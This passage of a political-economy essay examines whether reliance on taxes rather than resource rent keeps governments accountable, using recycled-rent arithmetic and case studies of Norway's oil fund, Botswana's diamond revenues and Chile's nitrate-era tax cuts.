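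The rent share still has some use for the claim about Norway, however. In the poor country, the rent equals everything else produced there, and a government that controls it could put much of the population on its payroll, while in the rich country the same money would barely cover a few benefits. Rent per person shows how much a government has to spend, but the rent share better indicates how many people it could make dependent on that spending.

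The denominator also matters when researchers control for income. Richer countries tend to be more democratic, so studies usually compare countries with the same GDP per person. Because GDP includes oil, this means comparing Kuwait with countries that became rich through industry. Without oil, Kuwait might have been much poorer, and poorer countries are often less democratic. Prichard and colleagues report that when the political scientist Michael Herb measured GDP without resource wealth in 2005, the negative link between resources and accountability disappeared.

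Herb's correction does not settle the matter. Resource exports can push up a country's currency and make its other industries uncompetitive, which economists call Dutch disease. If oil kept Kuwait's other industries small, comparing Kuwait with countries whose other industries are equally small leaves out part of the damage oil did. Subtracting oil from GDP also still counts the shops, ministries and building firms that oil money pays for, so an oil state can still look more developed than it would be without oil.

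### Saved revenue

A government's resource revenue can differ greatly from its resource spending. Suppose a state collects 50 in taxes and 30 from oil, so taxes provide 62.5% of its revenue. If it spends everything, taxes pay for the same share of its spending. If it puts 20 into a sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned investment fund, it spends 60 and taxes pay for 83% of that.

Citizens deciding whether they get good value for their taxes might care more about the 83%. But a ruler planning to do without taxpayers has gained from saving, because after ten years he has a fund worth four years of taxes, even before interest. The fund protects accountability only if something stops him from spending it. Its returns also complicate later statistics because they are neither taxes nor payments for oil sold that year. A state could stop pumping oil, live on the returns and appear to have no resource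 revenue.

### Recycled rent

Recycled rent is harder to spot because it appears in the accounts as ordinary income. Suppose a state receives 60 a year from oil and the country exports nothing else. The government taxes all income at 20% and spends all its revenue on public wages. People spend half of their after-tax income on local goods and services and half on imports.

The clerks and teachers paid with the 60 return 12 in tax and spend 24 of the remaining 48 locally. Shopkeepers then pay tax on the 24 and spend half of the rest locally, and the government uses the tax to hire more people. If Y is total income in the non-resource economy, then

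Y = 60 + 0.2Y + 0.4Y.

Y is the sum of 60 in public wages paid from oil, 0.2Y in public wages paid from taxes, and 0.4Y in local sales, which are half of the 80% that people keep. So Y is 150, taxes raise 30, and the state's total revenue is 90.

In the national accounts, this country has a non-resource economy two and a half times as large as its oil sector, an ordinary tax rate, and a tax reliance of 33%. But if its oil income fell to zero, so would the rest of its economy. Suppose private firms also export 40 of goods made entirely with local labor. Total non-resource income then becomes (60 + 40) ÷ 0.4, or 250.

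| | Oil only | Oil and private exports |
|---|---|---|
| Non-resource economy | 150 | 250 |
| Part that depends on oil | 150 | 150 |
| Taxes on the non-resource economy | 30 | 50 |
| Total state revenue | 90 | 110 |
| Tax reliance as measured | 33% | 45% |
| Tax reliance without recycled rent | 0% | 18% |

In the country with private exports, the taxed non-resource economy and the tax it yields are both two and a half times as large as they would be without oil. Of the state's revenue of 110, only 20 comes from taxes that do not originate in oil.

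These figures are upper limits. The example assumes that people whose jobs depend on oil money would otherwise produce nothing, but many would farm, trade or work in factories, and Dutch disease may have drawn some of them out of those jobs. Saving also reduces the amount of oil money that circulates at home. If the state invested 40 of its 60 abroad each year, the part of the economy that depended on oil would fall from 150 to 50.

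Recycled taxes probably give citizens less bargaining power than other taxes. A government that pays a clerk 100 and deducts 20 could instead pay her 80 untaxed, and both would have the same money. She cannot threaten to withhold tax that her employer takes before she is paid. The deduction might still matter if seeing it made her ask where the money went, as the taxation treatment did for the villagers in Blora. Shopkeepers keep some bargaining power, even when their customers all earn public wages, because the state needs their cooperation to learn what they earn.

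### Which escapes fit

Norway fits the claim well. Oil and gas supplied about a quarter to a third of its state revenue on the available figures, and its rent share has not exceeded 12.3% in half a century of data. Recycled rent cannot account for most of its other revenue, because Norway already had a prosperous taxed economy in 1970, when the rent share was below 0.5%. It has also saved much of its oil revenue abroad, which limits how much of today's mainland economy depends on oil.

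Chile probably fits this explanation. Even in a record year for copper, mineral rent was less than a fifth of its GDP, and private companies mine much of the copper, so only part of the rent goes to the state. But the rent share does not measure how much of the budget came from copper, and Chile also had a large non-mining economy under military rule, when its government was not accountable.

Botswana does not fit the revenue version, though it seems to in the World Bank series, which leaves out its diamonds. When mining produced 40% of GDP, the other 60% may have depended on it. On the assumptions of the recycling example, if the state spent 24 of those 40 points at home, that spending would account for all of the other 60. This overstates the dependence, since Botswana had farmers and cattle owners before it had diamond mines, but the size of the non-mining economy is still weak evidence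 that the government needed its taxpayers.

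## Norway: a tax state before oil

Norway fits the claim best of the three countries, but it also had almost everything else that writers credit for its success. When drillers found oil in the North Sea in 1969, Norwegians had been electing a parliament for a century and a half, and that parliament had had the power to bring down governments for 85 years. Norway was also a tax state, meaning one funded mainly by taxes on its own people and firms.

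### The country that found oil

The constitution of 1814 gave the parliament, the Storting, the power to tax, and a tax lapses unless a new Storting renews it. Norway kept this safeguard, whereas Castile's cities lost a similar one, won with the *millones*, within a few generations. Norway shared a monarch with Sweden until 1905, and its ministers answered to the king in Stockholm rather than to the Storting. The Liberals, who drew on rural voters, teachers and town intellectuals, wanted governments to depend on the Storting's support. The Conservatives, who united senior officials with some business interests, resisted. Cappelen, Fagerberg and colleagues date the Liberals' victory to 1884 in *The Decline of Social Democratic State Capitalism in Norway*.

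That fight was mainly over the king's veto and whether ministers had to attend parliament, so it is a poor example of taxpayers gaining a say in government in return for their taxes. Taxes did affect who could vote, though, because a reform in the same years gave the vote to men who paid tax on an income above a fixed minimum. All men could vote from 1898 and women on the same terms from 1913, so Norway had stopped tying the vote to tax payments more than half a century before it found oil.

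In 1900 Norway was one of Europe's poorer countries, with a GDP per person about 40% below Denmark's. It exported timber and fish, and then used hydroelectric power to build up industry. *Mineral Rents and Social Development in Norway* (Mehlum, Moene and Torvik, 2011) argues that this early industry helped prepare the country for oil. Factories produced a labor movement that wanted the gains from natural resources spread widely, and wider voting rights gave it seats in parliament. Proportional elections made it harder for a narrow group to take the resource income. Where each district elects one member, a party can win power with a quarter of the votes (half the votes in half the districts), while under proportional representation it needs about half of all votes, alone or with partners. Unions and a strong employers' association also checked the state and each other.

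Norwegian governments had experience with resource rent as well. In the early twentieth century, private companies needed state concessions to develop waterfalls, and *Avoiding the resource curse?*, a history of Norway's natural resource policy since 1900, describes strong state regulation from the start. Politicians took the same approach to oil. In the early 1970s they agreed on principles known as the ten commandments, which included national control of all offshore activity and a state-owned oil company. They also made foreign companies take Norwegian partners. This matters for the labor version of the claim, because foreign crews could have run an offshore industry with little help from Norwegians. The policy gave Norway its own oil workforce, and according to Mehlum and colleagues, the unions in the oil companies informally monitor the managers.

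Norway was not especially rich before oil, although many accounts say it was. According to *Can Norway Be a Role Model for Natural Resource Abundant Countries?*, its GDP per person from the 1950s to the 1970s was low by the standards of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and even further below Denmark's and Sweden's. But the state could collect taxes. Manufacturing made up about 20% of GDP, workers paid tax on their wages, and the government introduced a value-added tax in January 1970. Oil rent was still negligible that year, so the government funded almost all its spending from other sources. Holden lists a capable bureaucracy among Norway's advantages, and that bureaucracy included the officials who collected this revenue.

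### Oil in the budget

The Norwegian state takes most of the country's oil rent. According to Norwegian Petroleum's *The government's revenues*, oil companies pay a combined marginal tax rate of 78% on their profits. The state also owns shares in many fields directly and collects dividends on its 67% stake in Equinor, formerly the state oil company Statoil.

The figures below are for central government and come from the Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *Fiscal policy in 2026*, a chapter of the government's October 2025 budget proposal. Those for 2025 and 2026 are estimates. The total for 2025, 2,280 billion kroner, is roughly €210 billion.

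| Billion kroner | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total revenue | 2,323.8 | 2,280.0 | 2,269.6 |
| Oil and gas revenue | 750.7 | 695.0 | 557.4 |
| Taxes from the mainland | 1,397.8 | 1,421.4 | 1,560.2 |
| Other income | 175.3 | 163.7 | 152.0 |
| Tax reliance | 60% | 62% | 69% |
| Tax reliance if the oil fund's interest and dividends count as revenue | 51% | 52% | 57% |

Oil and gas supplied about 30% of revenue in 2025 and about 25% in 2026, compared with 24% in 2000–2003, though the earlier figure may not cover exactly the same revenue. On these numbers, Norway's tax reliance swings with the oil price but has no obvious downward trend. Part of the 2026 jump in tax reliance is due to timing, because a change in how employers pay over withheld income tax moved extra money into that year.

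More than half of Norway's oil revenue comes from taxes on oil companies. Counting these as ordinary taxes would overstate the tax share of revenue in 2025 as 79% instead of 62%.

The state pays its oil income into the Government Pension Fund Global, a sovereign wealth fund that invests abroad. Under a 2001 guideline, the state may over time withdraw only the fund's expected return, which the finance ministry estimates at 3% a year after inflation. To spend more than that, the government has to raise the money from people and firms on the mainland.

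The fund is so large, however, that this need for taxpayers is partly voluntary. The ministry expected it to hold 20,500 billion kroner at the start of 2026, about 13 years of mainland taxes. If the government abolished those taxes and kept its spending at the 2026 level, and the fund earned 3% a year after inflation, the fund could cover the gap for about 12 years, or about 18 if oil income also stayed at its 2026 level. Spending that much at home would probably cause severe inflation, and the money would eventually run out. But 12 years is three Norwegian parliamentary terms, and in the simple model of a ruler's choice, a ruler who did not expect to face the consequences would be tempted to spend the money. The guideline limits such spending, but a majority in the Storting could drop it.

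### The fund's growing share

No majority has done so, but the budget has come to depend on the fund. The ministry measures fund spending as the gap between government spending and non-oil revenue, adjusted for the business cycle and one-off effects. By this measure the fund paid for 21.5% of budget expenditure in 2024, and the ministry expected it to pay for 25.8% in 2025 and 26.8% in 2026. In 2001 the share was 3%, according to the OECD's *Norway maintaining the edge* (2026).

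Governments did this without breaking the guideline. The share of spending that the fund pays for is

withdrawal rate × value of the fund ÷ government spending,

and the withdrawal rate in 2026 was 2.8%, below the permitted 3%. It was the value of the fund that changed. It more than doubled between the start of 2020 and the start of 2026, and about 80% of the growth since the beginning of 2024 came from investment returns. If the fund doubled again relative to the budget and the government withdrew the full 3%, it would pay for 57% of spending. Norway could therefore move a long way from relying on its taxpayers without anybody voting for it to happen.

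In 2025 Norway's oil fund fell from above 20,000 billion kroner in February to just under 18,000 billion in April before it recovered. If it permanently lost half its value, 3% of what remained would be about 270 billion kroner short of planned fund spending for 2026. To make up the difference, the government would have to raise mainland taxes by about a sixth. Blöchliger and Jin, in the OECD's 2026 survey of Norway, list a large and lasting fall in the fund among the events that would force the government to tighten its budget considerably. The government would then depend much more on taxes, and it would still have the means to collect them.

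Taxes and social contributions outside oil fell from an average of 44.3% of mainland GDP in 2000–2009 to 42% in the following decade and just over 40% in 2025, according to Statistics Norway. Spending from the oil fund rose from very little to around 12% of mainland GDP over roughly the same period, so tax cuts can account for only a minority of the increase. Most of the money went into higher public spending.

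Part of the recent rise comes from the 85 billion kroner of support for Ukraine in the 2026 budget. If the fund paid for all of that support, it would cover about 24% of the remaining spending, still a larger share than in 2024. The Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *Key figures in the Revised National Budget 2026* (2026) later put fund spending at 12.6% of the mainland economy's trend GDP, down from 13.1% in the original proposal, but Statistics Norway had revised mainland GDP upwards in the meantime.

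On 7 October 2026 the minority Labour government proposed to spend 608.4 billion kroner from the fund in 2027, up from 583.4 billion in 2026, according to Solsvik and Wagner's Reuters report *Norwegische Regierung will mehr Geld aus Staatsfonds entnehmen*. The proposed amount is 2.7% of the fund's value, the same share as in 2026. The proposal must pass the Storting, where the government needs the votes of four other parties.

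### Does fund money weaken control of the government?

Norwegians often argue about the fund, but mostly about productivity and waste. The economist Martin Bech Holte started much of the recent debate with his 2025 bestseller *Landet som ble for rikt* ("The Country That Became Too Rich"). Ynetnews' *The hidden cost of prosperity* quotes him as saying "We've become heirs," and he wants large cuts in both taxes and public spending. Fortune's *How sparsely populated Norway amassed $1.8 trillion sovereign wealth fund* (2025) reports similar worries that dependence on the fund is making Norwegian industries less innovative. *The Economist* then asked whether a country can get too rich and, according to Life in Norway's *Has Norway Become Too Rich?*, presented Norway to foreign readers as a warning about wealth that comes too easily. None of this is yet an argument that Norwegians are losing control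 of their government.

Karin Kinnerud, an economist at BI Norwegian Business School, points out in Science Norway's *The Norwegian Oil Fund is valued at 1.7 trillion USD* that politicians of both left and right have put almost all the fund money of the past 15 years into higher spending and hardly any into tax cuts. She hypothesises that the steady flow of extra money has made it too easy for them to hand out funds. Tax bargaining theory gives a reason to worry about this. People whose taxes rise to pay for a new programme will ask whether it is worth the money, but they have less reason to oppose a wasteful programme when the fund pays for it.

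The remedies proposed in this debate would affect the state's reliance on taxes differently. Kinnerud thinks it would be logical to use some of the fund's income to lower taxes, but that would leave the government more dependent on the fund. Bech Holte's plan would do the same unless spending fell by more than taxes did. Blöchliger and Jin suggest lower taxes on labor and capital and higher ones on consumption, inheritance and property, and they support adding a medium-term spending plan to the fund guideline. Their proposals would do more to keep citizens paying for the state, though they are meant to promote growth and budget discipline.

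There is also contrary evidence. Citizens may watch oil money closely because they regard it as theirs. Listhaug's study of political trust starts from the possibility that state control of oil raises people's expectations while the fund keeps the wealth out of their reach. Voters annoyed that the government will not spend enough are still holding it to account, and the revenue version of the claim does not predict this for money they never paid in.

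Voters could still remove governments after the oil came. Mehlum and colleagues count 15 changes of cabinet between 1970 and 2011, and 13 of them moved power between the social democrats and the centre-right. Labour had governed from 1945 to 1965 with a break of only a few weeks. Its dominance ended before the oil came, so oil did not end it, but oil plainly did not entrench whoever was in office. Mehlum and colleagues think frequent turnover helped to protect the oil money, because politicians who expect to lose power soon would rather agree on rules that their opponents will keep.

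The cabinet has to negotiate its budget with the Storting every autumn, so it does not control the money alone. Moja Norwegia's *Budget 2027* (2026) reported that by 25 November 2026 four parties had agreed on a revised version of the 2027 budget but were still five votes short of a majority. The Greens were holding out for faster emissions cuts, and the Centre Party had wanted cheaper fuel. The four parties had added cheaper kindergartens, dental care for people over 75 and cheaper public transport, cut the diesel tax, and made the income tax cut smaller than the government wanted. But they settled many of their differences by spending more, the habit Kinnerud complains about.

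Norway fits the income version of the claim less well. Public spending is about 60% of mainland GDP, and disability benefits alone support about 14% of the working-age population. Some private income depends on oil too. A Norwegian government commission concluded in 2015 that demand from the oil industry had pushed up mainland jobs, wages and tax revenue, which is a form of recycled oil rent. Many Norwegians therefore live partly on money that the state controls, yet they still vote governments out. Law and union agreements protect their pay and benefits, so a minister cannot easily take them away from an opponent. The private economy is also large, so Norway is evidence only against the strong form of the income version, in which any widespread dependence on the state silences people.

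### Taxes or the older democracy

Mehlum and colleagues reverse the causation in the revenue explanation, describing Norwegians as keeping their taxes because they controlled the government. Fund spending in 2026 came to about 103,000 kroner per resident. Suppose the government could spend that money on public services worth the same to everyone or on a proportional cut in income tax. Someone earning half the average would get services worth 103,000 kroner or a tax cut worth about 52,000, while someone earning twice the average would get the same services or a tax cut worth about 207,000. Because a few very high incomes pull up the average, most people earn less than the average and would gain more from the services. A majority would then vote to keep paying taxes and spend the oil money in addition to the tax revenue.

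This assumes that people value public services at what they cost. If the fund has made wasteful spending easier, as Kinnerud suspects, voters with below-average incomes might also do better with a tax cut.

Castile's experience also suggests that institutions mattered. Its crown relied on silver no more than Norway's government relied on oil in 2025, but the crown could spend first and ask the Cortes for taxes afterwards. Norway's government needs the Storting's approval to withdraw money from the fund, just as it does to raise taxes, so it cannot use oil money to bypass parliament. That control came from a democracy that was already long established when oil was found in 1969.

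Norway already paid for its schools, hospitals and civil service out of taxes, so it could save much of its oil money when the revenue became large. Elections alone could not have made this possible. A democracy with poor voters and a weak tax office would have been under great pressure to spend the money at once, and its taxes might never have grown. Saving in turn kept Norway's government dependent on taxpayers. Taxes and elections may each have protected the other, in which case it makes little sense to credit one over the other.

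Norway's taxes have fallen too little since 1969 for its own history to show whether taxation protected it from the resource curse. Researchers can instead compare Norway with similar countries that found much less oil. *The Norwegian Oil Bonanza and the Scandinavian Model in Comparative Perspective* does this for inequality and welfare spending, using a weighted mix of Nordic countries. A similar comparison could show whether oil has made Norwegian governments less accountable than they would otherwise have been. It could not show whether old democracy or heavy taxes had protected Norway, because Denmark and Sweden have both as well.

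## Botswana: elections in a state funded mainly by diamonds

Botswana had neither of the advantages that are hard to tell apart in Norway. At independence from Britain in 1966, it had held one general election, its tax office was weak, and British money paid for about half of its government. Diamond revenue later replaced the British money. If governments answer to citizens because they need citizens' taxes, Botswana's government had little reason to do so. This makes Botswana the hardest of the three cases for the claim.

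### What citizens could do

Botswana has held regular, competitive elections since 1965, and its courts have ruled against the government on issues important to ministers. In 2006 the High Court found that the state had unlawfully removed members of the San minority from the Central Kalahari Game Reserve. The government then let only the people named in the lawsuit return freely. International IDEA says the state has always respected laws and contracts, which overstates its record, given that case.

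Parliament has formal control of the diamond money. According to the African Development Bank's *Botswana's Mineral Revenues, Expenditure and Savings Policy* (2016), mineral revenue is pooled with all other revenue, and no ministry may spend money that is not in the estimates parliament has approved. Parliament must also approve every development project and its total cost. But the Botswana Democratic Party held power from the first election until 2024, so its ministers, unlike Norwegian minority cabinets, did not need the support of other parties to pass a budget.

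The electoral system helped the Botswana Democratic Party stay in power. In 2014 the party won 37 of the 57 elected seats with less than half the vote. Critics accused its governments of "soft authoritarian" tendencies, and in 2005 the president deported one of these critics, the Australian political scientist Kenneth Good. Citizens could question and restrain their governments, but until the party lost the 2024 election, almost sixty years after independence, it was unclear whether they could vote one out.

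### Where the money came from

Between 1964 and 1967, the years around independence, Britain supplied about £7.5 million of Botswana's £15.4 million of recurrent revenue and gave or lent another £4.9 million for development, according to Hansard, the record of debates in the British Parliament. In 1967–68 British aid came to 55% of recurrent and development revenue together (Hansard 1968). The minister who gave the earlier figures told the House of Lords that Botswana might have minerals, and that if so "it will change the position entirely".

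The first change in Botswana's finances came from customs revenue. Botswana belongs to a customs union with South Africa and some smaller neighbours, which pools import duties and excise taxes and divides them by a formula. A new agreement in 1969 gave Botswana so much more revenue that, according to Hansard (1970), the British government expected to stop its budget grants to the country at the end of 1971–72.

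Mineral revenue then grew rapidly from the mid-1970s. The state and De Beers jointly own Debswana, which mines nearly all the diamonds, and the government collects royalties, profit taxes and dividends. The African Development Bank's study estimates that this revenue equalled about 95% of all mineral rent between 1983 and 2014. Mining averaged 42% of GDP in 1985–94, 31% in the next decade and 22% in 2005–14, and its share of GDP has probably shrunk further since. Mineral revenue was about 30% of GDP in the late 1980s. In 2025/26 it was about 4%, judging by the GDP implied by the government's deficit forecasts.

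The table shows shares of total government revenue. The figures up to 2000 are calculated from Bank of Botswana reports and official statistics. Those for 2016/17 come from Ndlovu (2016), in *Fiscal Histories of Sub-Saharan Africa*. Those for 2025/26 are calculated from the revised estimates in the February 2026 budget speech, as reported by the government's Daily News.

| Year | Minerals | Customs union | Income tax outside mining | Sales tax or VAT | Other |
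|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 19% | 38% | 33% | 0% | 11% |
| 1985 | 51% | 13% | 8% | 1% | 27% |
| 1990 | 54% | 13% | 8% | 2% | 24% |
| 1995 | 47% | 15% | 7% | 4% | 27% |
| 2000 | 59% | 16% | 7% | 4% | 14% |
| 2016/17 | 35% | 24% | 21% | 12% | 7% |
| 2025/26 | 17% | 35% | 23% | 19% | 6% |

From 1985 to 2000, income tax outside mining and sales tax together supplied only 9 to 11% of revenue. Households contributed even less, because companies paid part of the income tax. Most of the "other" revenue in those years was income from the central bank, the Bank of Botswana, which invests the country's foreign reserves. Diamond exports had earned most of those reserves, so this income was largely delayed diamond revenue. Minerals and central bank income together provided about three quarters of revenue in 1985, 1990, 1995 and 2000.

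Customs revenue is harder to classify. People in Botswana paid much of it through the prices of imported goods, and counting all of it as their tax would raise their contribution to about a quarter. But a treaty formula sets Botswana's share, so shoppers could not withhold it and no assembly in Botswana voted on the amount. The share also depends largely on how much Botswana imports, and diamonds paid for most of its imports, so some of the revenue came indirectly from diamond rent.

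In the simple model of a ruler's choice, taxes that supply 10% of the budget are worth about 0.105 to the ruler, and escaping parliament is worth 0.405. He would be better off abolishing parliament unless he expected to lose at least another 0.3 in some other way. If the model is roughly right, something other than the need for taxes protected Botswana's elections.

The change between 1980 and 1985 is probably the best evidence against the revenue version of the claim. The big diamond mine at Jwaneng opened in 1982, and the share of revenue from income tax outside mining fell from a third to 8%. The 1980 figure may include some tax from mining companies, which would make the true fall smaller. Botswana still held elections in 1984 and 1989. According to the World Bank's *Public Expenditure and Development in Botswana* (1986), the government was about to receive more money than it could spend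 efficiently for at least five years, so it did not need extra revenue at the time.

Botswana had its own rule for limiting the use of diamond money, under which mineral revenue should pay only for investment. Its officials check this with the Sustainable Budget Index:

index = non-investment spending ÷ non-mineral revenue.

A value above 1 means that the government is using mineral money for some of its ordinary running costs. According to the African Development Bank, the index was below 1 in most years after 1983, though above 1 from 2001 to 2005. But the index can be below 1 even when taxpayers cover little of the running costs. If a state receives 50 from minerals, 25 from its central bank, 15 from customs and 10 from its citizens, and spends 45 on running costs, the index is 45 ÷ 50, or 0.9. This meets the rule although citizens paid for less than a quarter of those costs. The index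 also treats teachers' and nurses' salaries as investment. The rule has no legal force, so compliance depends on the ministers and members of parliament it is supposed to restrain.

### Who paid tax and who earned a living elsewhere

Few people in Botswana paid much direct tax, even when they could afford to. At independence beef was the main export, and the largest sector of the economy produced 39% of GDP, according to the World Bank's *Botswana's Success*. Big cattle owners were among the richest people, yet in a 1986 report the World Bank was still urging the government to tax farm incomes more evenly. The Bank also noted that the district income tax seemed to cost as much to collect as it raised. Ndlovu argues that diamonds slowed tax reform, and calls the income tax rates that Botswana adopted in 2011 among the lowest in the world. People paid no tax on their first 36,000 pula of annual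 income, then worth several thousand dollars.

Cattle owners came closest to having a living independent of the state, as the income version of the claim requires, though a state body, the Botswana Meat Commission, bought and exported much of their beef. Many men worked for foreign companies in South African mines. Colonial taxes had helped to send them there. In 1911 one chief, Seepapitso II, ruled that men who could not pay should "be sent away to work". Miners in Johannesburg did not need to fear the government in Gaborone, but they were away for much of the year, which made it hard to organise at home.

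By the mid-1980s many villagers got a major part of their income from the government or from relatives who earned wages. The state often paid these wages too, having used diamond money to expand its schools, clinics and offices. On the income version of the resource curse, this dependence should have made people cautious about opposing the government. But public employees had become numerous and organised enough to do so. In 2011 they went on strike for about two months, and the government dismissed many of the health workers who took part. The public employees' union federation then backed the opposition in the 2014 election.

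So the income version of the argument holds only in a modest form. Independent livelihoods were common when Botswana's political system was taking shape, and the most powerful people had private wealth in cattle. That could explain why the country's first rulers did not try to control everyone's livelihood, but it does not explain why accountability continued once so many people depended on diamond money.

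The labor version fits Botswana somewhat better, because the state still depended on its citizens' labor. Diamond mining employs few workers for the money it earns, and expatriates filled many skilled jobs, but the teachers, clerks and police were mostly citizens. Botswana also had no army until 1977, so in its first decade the government had no soldiers to use against voters and no officers who might seize power. It had already held three elections by the time large diamond revenues arrived. Botswana is therefore not a counterexample to the labor version, as it is to the revenue version, but this doesn't show that the need for workers made its rulers accountable.

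### Bargains with chiefs

Botswana had tax bargaining before it had diamonds, though chiefs did the bargaining. British officials introduced a hut tax in 1899 after discussing it with the chiefs, who collected it and kept 10%. Ndlovu credits these consultations with preventing the kind of tax revolts that broke out in neighbouring colonies. The chiefs' objections also stopped a tax on bicycles in 1938 and delayed a graded tax, which rose with people's wages and livestock, from 1939 to 1949. In 1954 their council blocked an income tax on African traders.

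After officials imposed changes on the chiefs in 1932 and took tax collection away from them, revenue from the main tax on Africans fell 70%, from £31,921 in 1931–32 to £9,624 two years later. Ndlovu attributes the decline largely to the quarrel with the chiefs, but cattle disease had also struck and officials had cut the tax from 28 shillings to 15. The cut alone would have lowered revenue by just under half, so disease and the chiefs' lack of cooperation must account for the rest. The government returned tax collection to the chiefs in 1938.

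These bargains gave chiefs a say, and some chiefs abused it by collecting more than the law allowed. Most taxpayers got little directly from the bargains. Ndlovu thinks the habit of consulting people about tax survived independence and still helps the state collect revenue. If so, taxation may have shaped Botswana's politics long before diamonds made taxes unimportant, but only as one of the old institutions in the rival explanation.

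That explanation is best known from *An African Success Story*, where Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson credit Botswana's "institutions of private property" for its good economic policies. According to GSDRC's summary of the paper, they argue that British rule did little to alter Tswana political institutions, which included public assemblies where chiefs had to hear criticism. At independence the chiefs and cattle owners were powerful and wanted secure property for their own benefit. Robinson's later paper, *Botswana as a Role Model for Country Success*, traces the country's stable and accountable government to the Tswana states of the past 200 years.

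Taxpayers play almost no part in this account. The cattle owners wanted the state to protect their herds and paid little tax in return. Diamond revenue made that arrangement easy to keep, since the government could build schools without taxing cattle. Acemoglu and colleagues think the rents were also large enough to give the main political actors a reason to leave the system alone. Dunning's argument about wealthy elites predicts much the same for a country as unequal as Botswana, which is one of his cases. Ndlovu objects that Botswana's institutions cannot have been as good as Acemoglu and colleagues say, because its tax system was so weak in 1966. That is a fair point about the tax office, but it also means that Botswana's democracy began without the tax administration that bargaining over taxes needs.

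### The diamond slump

Demand for natural diamonds has been falling since about 2023, partly because laboratory-grown stones have become cheap and common. Botswana's economy shrank by 3% in 2024 and was expected to shrink by about 1% in 2025, according to Club of Mozambique's *Botswana's diamond stockpile swells as gem price slump persists*. Debswana suspended work at some of its mines. At the end of 2025 the country held 12 million carats of unsold diamonds, nearly twice the 6.5 million that the government allows.

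Mineral revenue has historically averaged 25.3 billion pula a year, but the 2026 budget speech put it at 12.06 billion for 2025/26. To replace the missing 13.2 billion, the government would have to collect 44% more from VAT and non-mining income tax. The accounting firm PwC puts Botswana's taxes at 13.4% of GDP, compared with an African average of 16.1%. Raising them to that average would bring in about 8 billion pula more, 60% of the shortfall. Savings can't cover the rest for long, because the Government Investment Account holds only 2.91 billion, about two weeks of revenue.

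In 2025 the government proposed raising company tax and the top rate of income tax by 1.5 points, then paused the plan for further consultation, according to the tax news service Regfollower. In February 2026 it proposed larger increases. The top rate of income tax would rise from 25% to 27.5% on earnings above 400,000 pula a year. Company tax would rise from 22% to 24.5% according to the newspaper Mmegi, though the Daily News report of the speech gave the increase as 3%. More goods would also carry VAT. The finance minister, Ndaba Gaolathe, defended the proposals, arguing that every nation needs enough revenue to provide services, according to Your Botswana's *Diamond slump spurs Botswana to propose raising income taxes* (2026).

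Officials now have to persuade people to pay taxes, and tax bargaining should begin at this point. Phodiso Valashia, the acting head of the revenue service, said in March 2026 that many citizens and businesses were sceptical about taxation and about whether his agency could administer it fairly (The Tswana Times, 2026). This is one official's impression, not a survey, but he had no obvious reason to exaggerate. In November the finance ministry held a budget *pitso*, or public meeting, with businesses and civil society groups, after similar sessions for young people and local authorities, according to the Daily News. Botswana held such meetings well before the slump, though, so they are not a new concession to taxpayers.

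Botswana's government has come to rely more on taxes mainly because diamond revenue fell. Income tax outside mining and VAT supplied 34% of revenue in 2016/17 and 42% in 2025/26. If mineral revenue had been at its historical average in 2025/26, these taxes would have supplied 36%, so the loss of diamond revenue accounts for about three quarters of the increase.

The longer trend fits the revenue version better. These taxes supplied about a tenth of revenue in 2000 and a third in 2016/17, though the two figures come from different series. Over roughly the same period the governing party lost its majority of the vote, and it lost power in 2024. Perhaps people who had begun to pay VAT and income tax also began to expect more from the government. But the party had also split in 2010, the government had a dispute with its own employees in 2011, and Botswana had become more urban and better educated.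 The tax increases cannot explain the 2024 result, since they were proposed only after the election. Falling diamond income may have mattered more directly, by leaving the party less to spend on its supporters and increasing the number of unemployed voters.

The slump will test the revenue version only if mineral income stays low and people pay more tax. If that version is right, taxpayers should then gain some new control over the government, such as a legally binding spending rule or a parliament that amends budgets more often. Such a change would be hard to credit to taxes alone, because a new government took office just as the money ran short. High unemployment, at 27% overall and 40% among young people, also limits how many citizens the state can tax.

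In February the government forecast a deficit of 8.9% of GDP for 2026/27, but by September it had cut the forecast to 3.1%. Reuters' *Botswana sharply reduces budget deficit forecast on revenue boost from central bank* (2026) reports that the government credited higher revenue from the central bank and tighter spending. The central bank's money came without any bargain with taxpayers, but public debt is still heading towards 45% of GDP, so the government remains under pressure to tax.

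## Chile: nitrate, copper and the military's reserved share

Chile has had two resource eras with opposite tax policies. Between about 1880 and 1930 it relied on nitrate, a mineral fertiliser, and Congress abolished or gave away most taxes on Chileans' own income and property. Since the 1950s it has relied on copper but has also taxed the rest of the economy heavily. This history does not fit the idea that the need for taxpayers keeps governments accountable, because Congress was at its strongest in the nitrate years and the military dictatorship of 1973 to 1990 came in the copper years.

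### How nitrate replaced taxes

Chile was building a modern tax system before it had much nitrate. Officials surveyed the country's farms for a land tax in the early 1830s, and in 1879, during a fiscal crisis, the government began to tax income, wealth and inheritances. *The politics of direct taxation in Chile, 1870s-1890s* (Nazer Ahumada and Llorca-Jaña, 2024) describes a 3% tax on higher salaries, a 0.3% tax on financial assets and wealthy people's urban property, and an inheritance tax of 1 to 8%. By 1880 these taxes supplied 3.3% of ordinary revenue, which was a lot for Latin America at the time. Civil servants paid about two thirds of the salary tax because the state knew what it paid them, while many private employees avoided it by claiming to have daily or weekly contracts, which the law exempted.

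In 1879 Chile went to war with Peru and Bolivia, and by 1884 it had won the desert provinces that gave it a near monopoly on the world's nitrate. The government charged a fixed duty, payable in gold, on every 100 kilograms exported. Customs revenue rose from $4.5 million in 1879 to more than $20 million in 1882. Foreign farmers used the nitrate, so few Chileans had any reason to object to the duty.

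Congress then removed the other taxes one at a time. It abolished the salary tax in 1884 and the inheritance tax in 1891. It gave local councils the trade licences in 1888 and the land tax in 1892, partly to help the councils and partly to leave the president with less money. The central government collected no direct taxes from 1895 until 1916. Pedro Montt, one of the finance ministers who argued for abolition, thought money was never better placed than in taxpayers' pockets. Another politician, Alberto Gandarillas, warned in 1889 that removing the taxes one by one would "behead" the tax system. Despite the nitrate money, the budget was in deficit almost every year of the period.

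Nitrate allowed these decisions but did not force them, and Sabaté and Peres-Cajías (2025) call them deliberate policy choices in *The War of the Pacific and Chilean public revenues*. In *Resource abundance and public finances in five peripheral economies, 1850-1939*, Peres-Cajías, Torregrosa-Hetland and Ducoing (2020) estimate that taxes took 7% of the non-resource economy in the 1870s and an average of 4.5% between 1880 and 1919. Over the same years, the tax on resource production rose from 4% to 20% of its value.

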